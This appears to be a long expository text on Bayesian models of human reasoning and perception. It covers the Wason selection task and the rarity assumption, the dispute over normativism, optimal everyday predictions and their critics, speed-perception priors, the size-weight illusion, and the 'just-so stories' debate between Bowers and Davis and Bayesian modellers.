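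The tripe eater is certain to feel sick if the dependence hypothesis is true and has a 0.2 chance of feeling sick if the independence hypothesis is true. The overall chance is 0.6. If he feels sick, the probability of dependence rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. If he feels well, the dependence hypothesis is false and no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so the expected gain from questioning him is 0.61 bits.

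The probability that the sick person has eaten tripe is 0.1 / 0.28, or 0.36, if dependence is true, and 0.1 if it is not. Either answer from her shifts the odds a little, and the expected gain is 0.07 bits. If the person who feels well says he has eaten tripe, that refutes the dependence hypothesis, but the chance of this is only 0.05, and the expected gain is 0.05 bits. Questioning the person who has not eaten tripe gains nothing, because both hypotheses give him the same chance of feeling sick.

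| Card | Gain in bits when P(q given not-p) = 0.2 | Gain in bits when P(q given not-p) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| p (has eaten tripe) | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| q (feels sick) | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| not-q (feels well) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| not-p (has not eaten tripe) | 0 | 0 |

The order of the cards in the middle column matches the order of people's choices in the pooled experiments. In the right-hand column, half of those who avoid tripe feel sick anyway, so a sick tripe eater is weak evidence, and the gain for not-q is larger than the gain for q. With the other numbers unchanged, the two gains are equal when P(q given not-p) is a little under 0.25. The model therefore matches people's choices only if they treat both p and q as rare, which Oaksford and Chater call the *rarity assumption*. According to Oaksford and Chater, changing the prior odds rescales the gains but leaves the cards in the same order.

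Rarity is an odd assumption to make about Wason's cards, since half of all whole numbers are even. Oaksford and Chater reply that people bring expectations from ordinary life, where most of the properties we have words for belong to a minority of things. They also point out that Anderson estimated low probabilities for causes and effects, about a quarter, when he modelled people's causal judgements. But Anderson obtained those figures by fitting a model to behaviour. Oaksford and Chater acknowledge that testing the rarity assumption requires a study of the environment, but they had nothing comparable to Anderson and Schooler's counts of headlines and email.

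### Changing the frequencies and the stakes

Experimenters can set the frequencies themselves. In a 1994 study, K. N. Kirby asked people to check whether a computer had made mistakes in producing cards with a number from 0 to 1,000 on one side and a plus or minus sign on the other. For some, the rule was that a card with a 0 has a plus on its back, so p was true of about one card in 1,001. For others, the rule covered every number from 1 to 1,000, so p was true of nearly every card. In the model, not-q becomes more informative as p becomes more common, and the share of people who chose not-q rose from 49 to 73 per cent. Choices of p and q fell, also as predicted.

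In two further experiments, Kirby raised the probability of p from 1 in 100 to 90 in 100. Choices of not-q rose again, from 40 to 61 per cent and from 26 to 39 per cent. The model predicts that choices of q should fall, but they rose from 50 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 39 to 61 per cent in the other. Choices of not-p more than doubled in both, although the card's value in the model hardly changed. Oaksford and Chater report correlations of 0.87, 0.90 and 0.69 between the model and people's choices in the three experiments, but a high correlation across all the cards can hide a wrong prediction about the trend for one of them.

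Kirby fixed the probability of p, and Oaksford and Chater had to choose the other quantities. They assumed that q was as probable as p. They also took the computer's error rate as the prior probability of independence. Kirby had told participants in the second experiment that this rate was 10 per cent, but Oaksford and Chater used 1 per cent, reasoning that people would find 10 per cent unreasonably high for a computer.

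Some older experiments had varied rarity by accident. Johnson-Laird and Wason told people that one box held 15 black shapes and another held 15 white ones, all of them triangles or circles. People had to test the sentence "All the triangles are black" by asking to see as few shapes as possible. Everyone asked for all 15 white shapes, and nobody asked for more than nine black ones. Because half of the shapes were black, q was not rare, and the model correctly predicts a preference for not-q. However, this result doesn't distinguish the model's prediction from that of logic, since seeing that all the white shapes are circles is enough to prove the sentence.

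Another comparison uses a negated rule, "if there is an A, then there is not a 2", whose second half is true of most cards. In the studies that Oaksford and Chater pooled, people chose the 2, which could now falsify the rule, about three times as often as the 7. Oaksford and Chater attribute this to the loss of rarity. Jonathan Evans, who had discovered the effect, instead proposed that people pick the cards the rule mentions and ignore the "not".

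A change of purpose can also affect the answers. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 19-year-old. Oaksford and Chater argue that people here are enforcing a rule they take for granted, so the model should maximise expected utility instead of information. They set the benefit of catching an offender at 5 and the cost of a wasted check at 0.1. Kirby had told some participants that they could be fired for checking an innocent customer, and the share who would check a four-year-old fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Oaksford and Chater modelled this by raising the cost to 0.5. It is reasonable to suppose that a bartender and a scientist want different things, but Oaksford and Chater chose both the goal and the numbers after seeing the participants' choices.

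In *Optimal data selection*, a later review of such tests, Oaksford and Chater compare a revised model with its competitors and respond to experiments that other researchers presented as evidence against it. They conclude that "some version" of the model is still the best account of the task, a claim that is harder to refute than the version they published in 1994.

### The arbitration problem

Choosing p and q violates the norms of logic, but it can be a good choice for someone who wants information about rare properties. Psychologists who want to say whether people reason well therefore face the *arbitration problem* of deciding which norm applies.

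Even researchers who agreed on probability theory disagreed about which choices it justifies. Evans and David Over called Oaksford and Chater's model normatively incorrect, and Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis gives the same answer as logic. Oaksford and Chater defended their model in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), offering an equivalent measure of information to meet Evans and Over's objection.

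Part of the difficulty is that Wason's question is open to interpretation. If the rule covers only the four cards on the table, and their backs are unrelated, nothing on the back of the 2 can show whether the A and the 7 obey it. Turning over the 2 is then useless to a Bayesian as well. It becomes informative if the four cards are a sample from a larger population that the rule describes, as the people in the tripe example are. Wason's wording suggests that the rule covers only the four cards, but most everyday rules apply to more cases than anyone has in front of them.

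Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that people of higher cognitive ability were more likely to give the logical answer, and they inferred that logic was the right norm for the task. Oaksford and Chater's norm instead fits the majority's answers. In *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, Elqayam and Evans (2011) use this disagreement to argue that experiments cannot settle which norm is right. Someone must first decide which group's choices count as evidence for the right norm.

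Explaining the logical answer does not persuade most people either. In a 1969 experiment, Wason argued with people about their choices and eventually turned over the not-q card to show them a p on its back. By the end, 42 per cent had adopted the logical answer. This could mean that most people persisted in an error or that they were answering a different question.

### From "is" to "ought"

Elqayam and Evans object to what they call *normativism*, the idea that thinking reflects a formal system such as logic or probability theory and ought to conform to it. They reconstruct Oaksford and Chater's argument as follows:

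1. People behave in a way that approximates Bayesian probability.
2. This behaviour is successful.
3. Therefore, Bayesian probability is the right norm.

The premises describe what people do and how it turns out, but the conclusion is about how they should reason. David Hume questioned inferences of this kind in the eighteenth century. Elqayam and Evans give the example of someone who argues that we should not fly in aeroplanes because humans naturally fear heights. Adding the premise that we should act on our natural fears makes the argument valid, but the person making it must then defend that premise. Philosophers still dispute whether such inferences are always fallacious, and Elqayam and Evans think anyone who relies on one should have to show that it is an exception.

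They object to the claim that a system of reasoning is good in itself and that people ought to follow it. They accept statements about the best means to a given goal, such as "if you want information about these two hypotheses, ask the tripe eater". They would also keep norms in applied work, such as treating compulsive gamblers by teaching them probability.

For basic research, Elqayam and Evans propose keeping the mathematics without using it to evaluate people's reasoning. They take linguistics as their example. A schoolteacher may call "I don't know nothing" bad English, but a linguist describing African American Vernacular English includes double negation among its rules. Elqayam and Evans similarly treat Marr's computational level as a description of what people compute. This descriptive reading turns Oaksford and Chater's model into a hypothesis about which cards people choose. Kirby's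 results for the q card would then count against the model, whether or not choosing q is wise.

### Replies and a proposed repair

In 1994, Oaksford and Chater claimed only that people's choices could be adapted to an environment in which p and q are rare, and said that they "need not address the question of normative rationality". Elqayam and Evans direct their criticism mainly at later books, in which Oaksford and Chater do want a norm with its own authority. Oaksford and Chater wrote in 2007 that formal standards of rationality are "not prior to, but rather developed as part of, the explanation of empirical data". This passage makes the criticism seem partly fair.

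The psychologist Ulrike Hahn offers a better defence in *The Bayesian boom* (2014), where she separates two claims that Oaksford and Chater make. The normative claim is that probability theory suits everyday reasoning better than logic does, because everyday reasoning is uncertain. Support for this claim comes from philosophers of science, many of whom had given up Popper's falsification as an ideal, and not from counting what most participants do. The descriptive claim is that people's choices approximate what probability theory recommends, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it. Hahn adds that Oaksford and Chater's model brought precise quantitative predictions to a field that had mostly collected qualitative effects.

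Oaksford and Chater can avoid the fallacy if the two claims have separate support. They can use data to help show which problem people take themselves to be solving, and mathematics to identify the best solution to it. But neither can show that people *should* have been solving that problem when an experimenter gave them the selection task.

Other replies deny that psychologists could do without norms. *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011) argues that reasoning is a competence and that competence is itself a normative concept. When a competent adder writes that 7 and 5 make 13, we call it a slip because we have a standard of correct addition. Elqayam and Evans use "competence" in the linguists' sense, for the rules that a speaker in fact follows, but deciding which utterances follow those rules and which are slips again raises the question of a standard. Oaksford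 argued in 2014 that researchers appeal to norms whenever they interpret what a person is doing, so they cannot give a norm-free description.

In 2023, philosophers of science proposed modifying what they called "pure" Bayesian cognitive science. They accept rational analysis as a way of inventing models but object to how researchers then choose between them. A theorist adjusts a Bayesian model until it fits the known results, as with the rarity assumption in the selection task. A rival account also fits the results, but the theorist prefers the Bayesian one because it portrays people as rational. This is the opposite of the mistake Elqayam and Evans describe, because the theorist uses a claim about how people ought to reason to support a claim about how they do reason.

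The modified version keeps Bayesian mathematics as a norm but judges a model by whether it predicts new results. It also accepts that some errors are real. In one example, Tversky and Kahneman describe a fictional woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination. Most people think it more probable that she works in a bank and campaigns as a feminist than that she works in a bank. That cannot be right, because anyone who does both also works in a bank.

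According to the Bayesian explanation, people who are asked how probable a statement is instead judge how strongly the description of Linda *supports* it. The description supports her being a feminist but has no bearing on her shoes. The explanation therefore predicts that fewer people will make the error when the added detail is that she owns black shoes than when it is that she is a feminist, even though they think the shoes are more probable. Experiments supported this prediction. Explanations that attribute the error to the high probability of the added detail predict the opposite.

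## Everyday predictions and priors measured in the world

Oaksford and Chater had to assume that the properties in Wason's task are rare, because they had no counts. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, chose questions for which public records gave most of the frequencies. They told people how long something had lasted so far, or how much money it had made, and asked them to predict the total. One question was about a film that had taken 10 million dollars at the box office, and another about a cake that had been in the oven for 35 minutes.

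Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 350 undergraduates, in two groups of 208 and 142, to make one prediction about each of five quantities. For each prediction, they gave the student a starting value picked at random out of five. The instructions asked for intuitions and discouraged complicated calculations. Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the median answer for each starting value with the best prediction according to Bayes' rule. For seven of the nine quantities in the study, they took the prior from websites that listed such things as box-office takings and recipes, so they could not adjust it to suit the students' answers.

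### The best guess for each kind of total

The likelihood comes from assuming that we are equally likely to meet a man at any point in his life. If he will live to 80, the probability of meeting him in any particular year is 1/80. More generally, if the total is T, every observed value t up to T has a likelihood of 1/T, and values above T are impossible.

Film takings roughly follow a power law, since most films earn modest amounts and a few earn enormous ones. The prior probability of a total T is proportional to T^(−γ), and the larger the exponent γ is, the rarer big totals are. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

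posterior of T ∝ T^(−γ) × 1/T = T^(−(γ+1)), for T ≥ t

To find the probability that the total is larger than some value x, we integrate this expression from x upwards and divide by its integral from t upwards:

P(T > x, given t) = (t / x)^γ

Griffiths and Tenenbaum used the median of the posterior as the prediction, so the total is equally likely to be above or below it. Setting the probability to one half and solving for x gives

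predicted total = 2^(1/γ) × t

If the exponent γ is 1, the best guess is double the observed value. The γ that best fits real box-office takings, about 1.7, gives a multiplier of about 1.5. A film that has made 40 million dollars should therefore end up with about 60 million, and one that has made 6 million with about 9 million.

The same rule would give absurd predictions for lifespans. It would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and that her 75-year-old grandfather will live to 112. Men's lifespans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, so the best guess for a young or middle-aged man's lifespan is close to the mean. From about age 75, the best guess rises slowly and stays a little above his current age, so a man of 96 probably doesn't have much longer to live.

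The lengths of reigns and terms of office follow a third shape, the Erlang distribution, which rises to a peak and then falls off exponentially. The best guess for the total length is t + b × ln 2, where t is the time already in office and b sets the distribution's scale. This adds the same number of years whether someone has been in office for one year or 20.

Some earlier theorists, including J. R. Gott, had used a single prior, proportional to 1/T, for everything. Someone using it would double every number and expect an 18-year-old man to die at 36. If the students had done this, or multiplied everything by some other fixed factor, the result would have counted against Griffiths and Tenenbaum.

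### Matches and failures

| Quantity | Starting values | Records behind the prior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings | $1, 6, 10, 40 and 100 million | 5,302 films | Close match |
| Length of a poem | 2, 5, 12, 32 and 67 lines | 1,000 poems | Close match |
| Lifespan | 18, 39, 61, 83 and 96 years | A complete life table | Close match |
| Running time of a film | 30, 60, 80, 95 and 110 minutes | 233 popular films | Close match |
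| Term in the US House of Representatives | 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 years | 2,150 members | Close match |
| Baking time of a cake | 10, 20, 35, 50 and 70 minutes | 619 cakes | Fairly close match |
| Reign of a pharaoh | 1, 3, 7, 11 and 23 years | 126 pharaohs | Predictions too high |
| Time on hold to a box office | 1, 3, 7, 11 and 23 minutes | None | Prior fitted to the answers |
| Length of a marriage | 1, 3, 7, 11 and 23 years | None | Dropped |

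The students' predictions varied in shape from one quantity to another, as the Bayesian calculation required. This was true even of cake baking times, which follow an irregular distribution that no simple formula describes.

The students' predictions for the pharaohs had the right shape but were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum then asked 35 undergraduates how long a typical pharaoh reigned. The median answer was 30 years, which implies a scale parameter b of 17.9, compared with 9.34 from historical records. For a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, the model predicts a total reign of about 23 years if b is 17.9 and 17 or 18 years if b is 9.34. The model fitted the students' predictions well when it used the undergraduates' estimate. Most students probably had a rough idea of how reigns vary but did not know how short they were in ancient Egypt.

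The marriage question failed because 52 per cent of the students said that the marriage would last forever, so the median was useless. The telephone question failed as a test of optimality. Researchers disagree about how waiting times are distributed, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum tried all three families of prior and kept the one that best fitted the answers, a power law with γ = 2.43. They noted that this agrees with some recent studies of queues if people's predictions are nearly optimal, which is the claim they had set out to test.

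### Individuals and crowds

Each student made only one prediction about each quantity, so the researchers could not see how one person's predictions changed with the starting value. Every point in their comparison is the median of roughly 25 to 40 people's answers. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei suspected that the accuracy came mostly from combining so many answers. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, they replaced the ideal Bayesian with simulated people who each know only a few examples of the quantity. A crowd of these simulated people produces nearly the same averages.

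For example, suppose we ask a few hundred people to predict the lifespan of a 61-year-old man, and each of them thinks of one man who reached that age and gives his age at death. One person says 64 and another says 93. The median answer will be close to the true median for men who reach 61, even though nobody in the group knows that median.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people adopt priors that match the statistics of the world. Mozer and colleagues' result undermines this as a claim about individuals. The optimal input–output function may describe only the combined answers of students who never consulted one another, while each student computes something much cruder. The result casts less doubt on Griffiths and Tenenbaum's other conclusion, that everyday judgements are sensitive to priors. Someone who remembers three poems and three lifespans still makes different predictions for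 poems and lifespans, whereas someone who doubled every number would not.

Relying on a few examples may be a sensible way to save effort, like stopping early when adjusting from an anchor, but that would be a defence of resource-rational analysis rather than the original claim. To find out what individuals know, researchers can measure how much answers differ between people. Answers should vary more if each person relies on a few examples than if everyone knows the whole distribution. Researchers can also ask the same person for many predictions about one quantity.

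### What the records did not settle

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* (2013) that Bayesian modellers have too much freedom, even when they take their priors from records.

The records give each film's total earnings, but not when people hear how much it has earned so far. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that people were equally likely to hear any figure between zero and the final total. But big films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took 158 million dollars in its first three days and 533 million in total, so hardly anyone would have heard that it had made 10 million. A film picked from those showing now has probably earned most of what it will ever earn. For a film picked this way, the best prediction is substantially lower, and the students' predictions were too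 high.

The poem question has a similar problem. It asks about a friend's *favourite* line, and the model assumes that every line is equally likely to be chosen. Marcus and Davis found that, in a collection of favourite passages, most were first or last lines, with last lines about twice as common. If line 5 is someone's favourite, the poem may well end there. They also noted that a graph of total length makes the fit look better than it is, because anyone can tell that a poem with a fifth line has at least five lines. When they plotted the number of lines still to come, the model had some predictive value, but the students' answers clearly differed from its predictions.

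Marcus and Davis describe these as problems with the choice of prior, but the assumption about which moment or line comes up is part of the likelihood. If the students answered as though every moment were equally likely when in reality some are more likely than others, the model describes their predictions correctly, but those predictions are not optimal. The objection about films therefore counts against the normative reading but not the descriptive one. The graph of remaining lines counts against both.

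### Choosing the decision rule

Even with a fixed prior and likelihood, a theorist still has to say how people turn a posterior into a single answer. Griffiths and Tenenbaum used the median, which is the best choice if the loss is the size of the error. The mean is best if the loss is the square of the error, and the peak of the posterior is best if every wrong answer is equally bad, however close it comes. For lifespans these often give similar answers, but for films they don't. With the exponent that fits box-office takings, a film that has made 40 million dollars so far has these predicted totals:

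- peak: 40 million dollars, so no further earnings at all
- median: 60 million dollars
- mean: about 96 million dollars

All three rules are Bayes-optimal for some loss function. Griffiths and Tenenbaum at least used the same rule for every quantity, so they couldn't choose whichever one made each result look best. Marcus and Davis complained that different studies use different rules and that the theory doesn't determine which is right.

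Their main example is a study of communication by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman. A speaker sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and wants to refer to the blue circle in one word. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two. Frank and Goodman assumed that people choose words in proportion to how specific they are, which means the speaker says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. This fitted the data very well. Under standard decision theory, however, the speaker should always choose the best word, "circle".

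The choice of rule also changes what the listener should conclude. Suppose each object is equally likely to be the one the speaker has in mind, and the listener hears "blue". Under the proportional rule, the blue square has a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. If speakers always choose the best word, the listener can rule out the blue circle. Frank and Goodman had asked people to divide 100 dollars between the words by how likely they would be to use each. Marcus and Davis suspected that this wording encouraged people to spread their bets, and that nearly everyone would have said "circle" if simply asked which word they would use.

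### Choosing the tasks

Marcus and Davis also accused Bayesian modellers of selectively reporting tasks that people do well. In one study, people judged whether towers of blocks would fall. A model that combined Newtonian physics with slightly inaccurate perception predicted their answers closely, and the researchers took this as evidence that people generally apply Newtonian principles. When Marcus and Davis applied the same model to weights on a balance beam, it predicted that people would always get the answer right. But children and many adults make mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot.

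Marcus and Davis pair successes with failures in memory, word learning, social judgement and other areas. People predict a film's takings sensibly from a single figure, but an irrelevant anchor can distort their estimates. Marcus and Davis wanted a theory that predicts which tasks people will do well. Their list counts against drawing a general conclusion about human rationality from a few good fits, but it does not show how often people succeed, because they chose the failures as deliberately as others chose the successes.

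Six of the modellers, including Griffiths, Tenenbaum, Frank and Noah Goodman, replied two years later in *Relevant and Robust* (Goodman, Frank and colleagues, 2015). They defended the decision rule in their work on communication, where they had used "soft max", a rule that favours better options without always choosing the best, throughout. Marcus and Davis accepted this point in *Still searching for principles*, but replied that studies in other areas used different rules. For example, two studies of how people predict the path of a bouncing ball had used different rules for very similar tasks, and one of them had four parameters tuned to fit the data.

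Goodman and colleagues also wrote that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis". Marcus and Davis thought this sidestepped the problem. The quoted statement is correct about Bayesian models, since each is optimal only for its own assumptions. Frank (2013) had similarly said that calling a process optimal means it gives the best possible solution *relative to some problem*. But a reader who learns that everyday predictions are optimal will probably think that people make predictions about real films and poems as well as anyone could, which requires the assumptions to be true of films and poems.

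### Bayesian models without optimality

Tauber, Navarro and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited*, propose giving up the claim of optimality. They keep Bayes' rule as a hypothesis about how people combine what they expect with what they have just learned. They treat the prior as unknown and infer it from people's answers, rather than taking it from a life table or a film website. Bayesian statistics then serves both as a model of the person's reasoning and as the researcher's method for inferring what the person believes. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had already used simpler statistics to fit a prior to people's answers about waiting times.

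This approach lets researchers study people whose beliefs are wrong, like the students who overestimated the reigns of pharaohs, without having to explain the error away. They can also study quantities for which no records exist, and ask whether two people differ in what they expect or in how they use the evidence. The objection that real films earn most of their money early no longer matters, because the model doesn't describe how well people's beliefs match the world.

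The disadvantage of a free prior is that it can fit a great many answers. Suppose the likelihood and the median rule stay as they were in the 2006 experiment. If students had added 10 years to every pharaoh's reign so far, an Erlang prior with a b of about 14.4 would have made their answers optimal. *Any* set of median answers is optimal for some prior as long as each answer exceeds its starting value and the answers rise with the starting values. This is because some prior will always put half of the posterior probability above the answer for each starting value. The model could still fail if, for example, students predicted a longer total reign for a pharaoh who had ruled for seven years than for one who had ruled for 11, but this is a very weak test. Several priors will usually fit the same answers, so researchers also cannot infer a person's beliefs directly from their predictions.

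A descriptive model also explains less. If the prior comes from box-office records, we can say that people add about half to a film's takings so far because films tend to earn that much more, and perhaps that people learned this from experience. A prior inferred from people's answers explains the same prediction by what they expect films to earn, but doesn't explain why they expect it.

Researchers can recover some of this explanation by measuring beliefs separately and comparing them with the records. The follow-up on pharaohs did this on a small scale, using a different question to find out how long students thought a typical reign lasted. Their answer, 30 years, accounted for their predictions. It also showed where the error came from, since the distribution fitted to the records puts a typical reign at about 16 years.

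## Perceived speed, the size–weight illusion and the charge of just-so stories

Griffiths and Tenenbaum could look up how much films earn, but vision scientists had no such record of how fast things usually move across the eye. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, assumed that slow motions are more common than fast ones and used this prior to explain why people misjudge speed.

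One of these misjudgements depends on contrast. Pale grey stripes on a slightly darker grey background seem to drift more slowly than black and white stripes moving at the same speed. Weiss and colleagues treated the visual system's measurement of speed as noisier at low contrast. A noisier measurement is compatible with a wider range of speeds, so the prior, which favours slow speeds, has more influence. They connected this effect with drivers' tendency to speed up in fog.

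A simplified version, for motion along a line, shows how the calculation works. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero speed, and the measurement m equals the true speed v plus bell-shaped noise. Then

posterior of v ∝ exp(−v² / (2 × prior variance)) × exp(−(m − v)² / (2 × noise variance))

This is largest where v / prior variance = (m − v) / noise variance, which gives

perceived speed = measured speed × prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

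Suppose the measured speed is 10 degrees of visual angle per second and the prior variance is 16. If the noise variance is 1 at high contrast, the perceived speed is 10 × 16/17, or about 9.4. If the noise variance rises to 16 at low contrast, the perceived speed is 10 × 16/32, or 5. The choice of decision rule greatly affected the predictions about films, but it has no effect here because the mean, median and peak of a bell curve are the same.

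These numbers are invented. Dividing every variance by four leaves both perceived speeds unchanged, because only the ratio of the prior variance to the noise variance matters. Speed judgements alone therefore cannot show whether an observer strongly expects slow motion or measures speed poorly.

Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had "no direct evidence", theoretical or empirical, for the slow-motion prior. They could instead point to the many motion illusions that followed from this one assumption. But to match people's judgements quantitatively as well as in direction, they also added a "gain control" function, which converts a pattern's physical contrast into perceived contrast. According to Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience*, Weiss and colleagues justified this function only by saying that it improved the fit.

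### Patterns that look faster

In 2006, Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli tried to recover the prior from people's behaviour. They asked observers which of two moving patterns was faster, varying the patterns' speed and contrast. The variability of a person's answers across trials indicates how noisy her measurements are. Given that noise, the size of her errors at low contrast indicates how steeply her prior falls as speed increases. The recovered prior gave more probability to high speeds than a bell curve would, and the noise increased with speed and decreased with contrast.

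This improved on the 2002 work because the noise now had to account for the scatter in people's answers as well as their bias. The prior, however, still came from the judgements the model was meant to explain, so it could show what observers seemed to expect but not whether their expectations were right.

Peter Thompson and colleagues soon found that low contrast makes slow patterns look slower but often makes fast ones look faster. In the formula above, more noise can only reduce the perceived speed, so no prior of that kind can produce this reversal. Stocker and Simoncelli wrote that their model could have fitted the reversal "with a prior that increases at high speeds" if their data had shown it.

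Bowers and Davis object that only the data motivate the new prior. They also doubt that a single slow-motion prior would be optimal. An ideal observer would surely expect different speeds from an oncoming car and a leaf in the wind, and people can revise their priors quickly.

A prior that rises at high speeds is at least a claim about the world, which researchers could test by recording how fast images cross people's retinas as they walk, drive and look around. Until they do, they can use the prior to describe what observers do, but not to show that observers' errors are the best possible guesses in their surroundings.

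### Two boxes of equal weight

An illusion that Augustin Charpentier described in 1891 is harder for Bayesian models to explain. If someone lifts two boxes that weigh the same and seem to be made of the same material, the smaller one feels heavier. The illusion persists even when the person knows the weights are equal.

A simple prior predicts the opposite. Suppose both boxes weigh 400 grams, and from their sizes she expects the small one to weigh 200 grams and the large one 600. If she trusts her eyes and her hands equally, the small box should seem to weigh 300 grams and the large one 500. However much she trusts each, averaging expected and felt weight makes the larger box seem at least as heavy as the smaller one.

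Bayesian models of perception usually predict a pull towards expectation. *“Impossible” Somatosensation and the (Ir)rationality of Perception* gives the example of a circular outline, which could belong to a ball or to an elongated object seen end-on. People see a ball, presumably because that is the more likely explanation. The size–weight illusion, however, looks like a push away from expectation.

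Brayanov and Smith found in 2010 that expectations can bias weight estimates in opposite directions, depending on the task. The estimates that guided people's movements combined expectation and sensation much as Bayes' rule recommends, with a bias towards the expected weight. When people compared the weights of two objects, they exaggerated any departure from what they expected. Brayanov and Smith called this second effect "anti-Bayesian" and concluded that the nervous system has two strategies for estimating weight.

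An older explanation of the illusion was that people use too much force on the large box, so it comes up easily and feels light. But as *A mass-density model can account for the size-weight illusion* points out, lifters soon adjust their force to the true weights, and the illusion remains as strong as before.

### Three hypotheses about density

In *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, Peters, Ma and Shams (2016) argued that earlier models of the illusion had left out density. In their account, a person who lifts two objects considers three hypotheses: the objects are equally dense (prior probability 0.8), the smaller is denser (0.15), or the larger is denser (0.05).

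The feeling of equal weight then favours the second hypothesis, that the smaller box is denser. If the boxes were equally dense, the larger should feel much heavier, and it doesn't. Suppose, using invented likelihoods, that equal felt weights have a probability of 0.1 if the densities are equal, 0.8 if the smaller box is denser and 0.01 if the larger is. Multiplying these by the priors (0.8, 0.15 and 0.05) gives 0.08, 0.12 and 0.0005. After normalising, the probability that the smaller box is denser rises from 0.15 to about 0.6, so this hypothesis has the most influence on what the person feels.

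Whether the model makes the smaller cube feel heavier depends on numbers that Peters and colleagues set by hand. They described the logarithms of the volume and density ratios by a two-dimensional bell curve, with variances of 0.85 for volume and 1.2 for density and a correlation of −0.95. Under these settings, a cube with an eighth of the volume of another should be about 10.5 times as dense, and so about 1.3 times as heavy. Combining that expectation with the feeling of equal weight makes the smaller cube seem somewhat heavier. If density had the same variance as volume, the smaller cube should be only about 7.2 times as dense, and so slightly lighter than the larger one.

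Peters and colleagues report that the size–weight illusion survives many changes to their model's settings, including any density variance between 0.9 and 2. They also measured the illusion in 30 people, who lifted pairs of equally heavy cubes with sides of 5 to 15 centimetres, in sets weighing 150, 350 or 550 grams. In a second experiment, they told another 30 people that the smaller cube in each pair was denser and asked them to guess the weights without touching the cubes. These people lifted the cubes on another day, and Peters and colleagues compared the guesses with the weights they then reported. They say they confirmed a novel prediction of the model.

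The evidence is mixed on whether this was progress or a rescue. Part of the account has support from outside the illusion. Earlier measurements of everyday objects had shown that smaller things tend to be denser, and researchers had already used competing hypotheses to explain other kinds of perception, such as how people judge the shape of a surface that may be matte or shiny. But the same measurements show that larger things are still usually heavier. The model depends on a hypothesis that the smaller object is dense enough to outweigh the larger, which everyday experience gives people little reason to hold. The experiments also used only pairs of equal weight, so they could not show whether the model was right about weight in general.

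### Bowers and Davis's three arguments

Four years before this account of the illusion appeared, Bowers and Davis considered such revisions typical of Bayesian psychology. Their title alludes to Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, a collection of invented explanations for traits such as the leopard's spots and the camel's hump. They called Bayesian models just-so stories because a modeller with enough freedom can present almost any behaviour as optimal.

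Bowers and Davis mainly argue that the evidence from psychology is weak. Modellers can change the prior, the likelihood or the utility function after seeing the data, and they rarely show that the result predicts behaviour better than a simpler, non-Bayesian theory. Bowers and Davis argue that the evidence from neuroscience is weaker still, since mathematicians have shown how groups of neurons *could* carry out Bayesian calculations, but hardly anyone has shown that they do. They also object to letting an analysis of the ideal solution guide the search for theories. They think many features of the mind come from its evolutionary history and the way it processes information, and have nothing to do with the problem it is solving.

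Dennis Norris's "Bayesian reader", a model of how people recognise printed words, is one of their examples. Its prior for each word is the word's frequency in the language, which explains why people recognise common words faster. People also recognise words faster if they learned them early in life, and Norris suggested that this too could go into the prior. When experimenters flash "table" for 50 milliseconds before showing it in capitals, people recognise the capitalised word faster, and the model explains this by a temporary rise in the word's prior. Norris and his colleagues also replaced the model's scheme for coding letters, because the first version could not explain why "talbe" helps people recognise "table". Yet in 2006 Norris had written that data had not influenced the model "in any way".

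Each of these changes may have been sensible, and Bowers and Davis do not blame modellers for dropping what fails. They object to crediting the models' success to the assumption of optimality when so much of it comes from fitting the models to data.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Norris was one of the four modellers who replied. In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues say the critics had mistaken a framework for a model. A model makes specific assumptions about a specific phenomenon, and an experiment can refute it. A framework, such as the germ theory of disease, is a set of tools for building models, and no single experiment can refute it. Scientists keep a framework if it leads to new, correct predictions and abandon it if its models need constant patching.

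They also deny that they are usually trying to show that people are optimal. Working out the best solution is a way of finding explanations. If people's behaviour matches that solution, researchers can give a *teleological explanation*, which explains behaviour by what it is for, and say that people act as they do because it solves the problem well. Researchers need not think that people calculate the solution exactly, which is often impossible. For example, recognising a smell by exact inference over some 1,000 types of receptor would take far too much computation.

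Griffiths and colleagues say that other models are just as flexible, but their flexibility is less visible. Designers of neural-network models of reading often build in the logarithm of word frequency because it fits the data, whereas in Norris's model the role of frequency follows from treating it as a prior. Griffiths and colleagues also cite the prediction that if each person learns something from the previous person and passes it on, the information should gradually change until it matches the learners' shared prior. Researchers can test this prediction with any kind of material and use it to estimate priors.

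In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis were surprised to hear that optimality was not the point. They cite the titles of Bayesian papers, including *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*. In that paper, the gain control function changed how the model treated evidence, but Weiss and colleagues emphasised that motion perception is close to optimal and did not present the function as a discovery about vision. Bowers and Davis add that they had questioned the common claim that Bayesian models have fewer free parameters than others, and had never said that they have more.

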